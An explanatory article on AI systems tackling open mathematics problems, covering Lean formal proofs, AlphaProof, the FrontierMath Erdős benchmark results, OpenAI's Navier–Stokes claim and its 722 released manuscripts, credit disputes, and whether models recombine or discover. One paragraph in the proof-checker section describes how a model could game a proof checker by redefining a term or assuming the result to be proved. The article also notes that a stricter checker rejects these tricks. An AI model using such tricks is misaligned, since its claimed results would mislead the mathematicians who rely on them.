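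### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

Open problems have no answer key, but researchers can ask for a formal proof, which is written in a programming language such as Lean and in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person might write that the sum of two even numbers is "clearly" even, but in Lean they would have to write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and cite the rule that turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*). A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof.

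This makes mathematics a bit more like Go, because a system can make millions of attempts and have each one checked exactly. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, learned this way. DeepMind used a language model to translate maths problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean verified. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, which were only about a thousandth of the final collection. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where all the problems have known solutions.

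A problem mistranslated into Lean does little harm in training, since proving the wrong statement is still useful practice. A mistranslation matters much more when someone claims to have solved an open problem. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions another team's work on Erdős problem 741, which uses the word "density". The word has more than one meaning for an infinite set of numbers. An AI agent disproved part of the problem under one meaning and proved that part under a second. It remains open under a third. Both proofs were correct, and Lean accepted them.

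A model could also cheat by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or by adding the result it is supposed to prove as an assumption. A stricter checker called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, rejects both tricks. No checker can show that a result is new or interesting, or where its main idea came from.

A formal proof can also be far longer than a written one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The written proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain, so the formal version had to prove that theorem too. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail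 a test that accepts only Lean.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies tend to announce the open problems their models solve and not the ones they fail on, and they often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each difficult enough that a person who settled it could publish the result in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

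GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. It also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but the researchers had underestimated its prices, and the true cost of $405 exceeded the limit. In further attempts with larger budgets, it settled five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
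| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra never settled 63 of the conjectures, and it tried 56 of those between two and five times.

The checking here is unusually good. Comparator verified each proof, and Bloom reviewed the AI-written formal statements. Fifty other statements came from Google DeepMind's public library of formal conjectures. Epoch AI warned at the launch that some statements might still contain errors and said it was looking for more experts to review them.

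One of the successes went well beyond what Erdős had asked for. In problem 126, you take a set of *n* whole numbers, add every pair, and count the different primes that divide the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős later asked for any improvement. GPT-6 Astra showed that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. When *n* is a million, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, though both results leave out a constant factor.

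The list is already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 solved problems by 29 October, many of them in a large OpenAI release that month.

### One proof, step by step

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962 and has a short proof. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

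If *k* is 4, for example, a graph with more than *n* edges must contain both trees with four vertices, a row and a star with three arms. Exactly *n* edges wouldn't be enough, because a graph made of separate triangles has as many edges as vertices, but each triangle has only three vertices and can't contain either tree. Mathematicians already had an easy proof that twice as many edges would be enough, and had proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

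GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the same quantity in two ways. For each order of a graph's *n* vertices, it counts how many vertices are joined to the first one. It then adds up these counts for all *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Each vertex comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders and contributes its number of edges every time. Since each edge has two ends, a graph with *m* edges gives a total of 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.

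For the second count, suppose the graph doesn't contain a certain tree with *k* vertices. The total is then at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, or an average of *k* − 2 per order. The proof shows this by induction, from small trees to large ones. The smallest tree is a single edge, and a graph with no edges has a total of zero. Each vertex added to the tree raises the limit by one per order.

Here is one way to see why, in the case where the new vertex becomes the tree's starting point. Take an order in which a vertex V is joined to the first vertex, F, and suppose the smaller tree already grows from F among the vertices before V. Now swap F and V. V comes first, it is joined to F, and so the larger tree grows from V. The swap can fail if the smaller tree needs V itself, but in each order that happens for at most one vertex, the one that completes the smaller tree. (Trees that branch at their starting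 point need a further rearrangement.)

Together, the two counts show that a graph without the tree must satisfy 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Any graph with more edges therefore contains the tree. For example, with five vertices and six edges, the first count is 2 × 6 × 24 = 288. If a four-vertex tree were missing, this count could be at most 2 × 120 = 240, so the graph must contain both four-vertex trees.

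Counting something twice, averaging over all orders and building a tree one vertex at a time are standard techniques in this field. The choice of what to count seems to be new, as does the discovery that each extra vertex lowers the count by only one per order, which is exactly what the conjecture needs. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". They also say that mathematicians haven't properly digested any of the five solutions yet, so someone may still find a close precedent. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects it will take time to work out how it relates to the large body of earlier work on the problem.

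### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased system had proved that this can happen. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. The vortex shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

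A smooth outside force also acts on the fluid. The official version of the problem allows such a force, but the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another AI model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters the work cost "millions of dollars".

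Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but that the result still had to withstand further scrutiny. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can rerun the check, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute and mathematicians will decide whether the result meets the prize's criteria. The institute had not accepted the result in the days after the announcement, and OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. The logic is probably sound, but experts still have to agree on what the proof establishes.

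### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem.

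Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first failures within two days. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 more manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The other 58% depend on human readers, who have had time to check only a few. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable,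 but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some of the solutions are written in a way that makes them harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

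OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that it hasn't endorsed them. Either way, the group's advice on publishing isn't a check of the proofs.

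OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family corresponds to one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. But some families may have come from several problems, and the model may have solved others that OpenAI left out. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

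The solutions to problems on Bloom's list are probably the strongest evidence in the release. Bloom chose those problems as difficult and important before anyone knew which ones a model would solve, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs.

### Disputes over whose skill a result reflects

People can disagree about who deserves credit even for a correct proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes that leaves out the fluid's resistance to flow. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the two had found a breakdown when an outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved Millennium problems.

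Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof but acknowledged that its method was similar to theirs. OpenAI has since credited the two for their concurrent work on the Euler problem. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute, because a copied proof can be identical to one found independently.

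The pair had also used AI models for their own result, and The Dreamers, an online outlet, reports that they built on an earlier strategy by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

A smaller dispute concerned the citations in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an OpenAI paper from August that presented ten results on old problems, all with Lean proofs. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its first press release that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least ten years.

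The same question came up in biology. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's account that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen disputes the credit and says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

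Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can help with a discovery that other people had mostly made. But if the group is right, the case is poor evidence that Claude can go beyond what people know. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to compare what the group gave it with what it produced. The Erdős benchmark avoids this problem because nobody helps the model during an attempt, and the papers it can search are at least four years old.

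### Recombination or discovery

The models may have produced these results by recombining human work. People posed the problems, invented the techniques and wrote the papers the models learned from, which fits the view of language models as a cultural technology. Adamczewski and Bloom give this reading some support, writing that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and that the solutions made straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They add that even a famous open problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed.

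The other reading applies the standard mathematicians use for each other. They credit a person with a discovery for a correct proof that nobody had before, even if every technique in it is familiar. A graduate student who had found the proof of problem 548 would be well known by now, and no one would object that double counting is in the textbooks. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote of OpenAI's Riemann result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", which is one of the highest honours in mathematics. A mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited the system behind the unit distance result with "original ingenious ideas".

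These readings are compatible, because the first is about where the parts of the proof came from and the second is about who first combined them. On either reading, the proof of problem 548 is evidence against the ceiling claim, because mathematicians had those parts for decades and didn't find the combination. We can't tell from the proof whether reinforcement learning gave GPT-6 Astra a new ability or made a rare one more reliable.

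The recombination view is stronger on the matter of who comes up with the questions. People wrote every problem on Bloom's list, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model has started to find questions too. Several of them doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked whether the model had come up with them.

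Research is harder to judge when it has no precise question and no automatic check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar result. Two projects are a very small sample, and stronger models have since come out. But the agents had no tool like Lean to check their conclusions, so an error of judgement could go unnoticed until an expert read the results.
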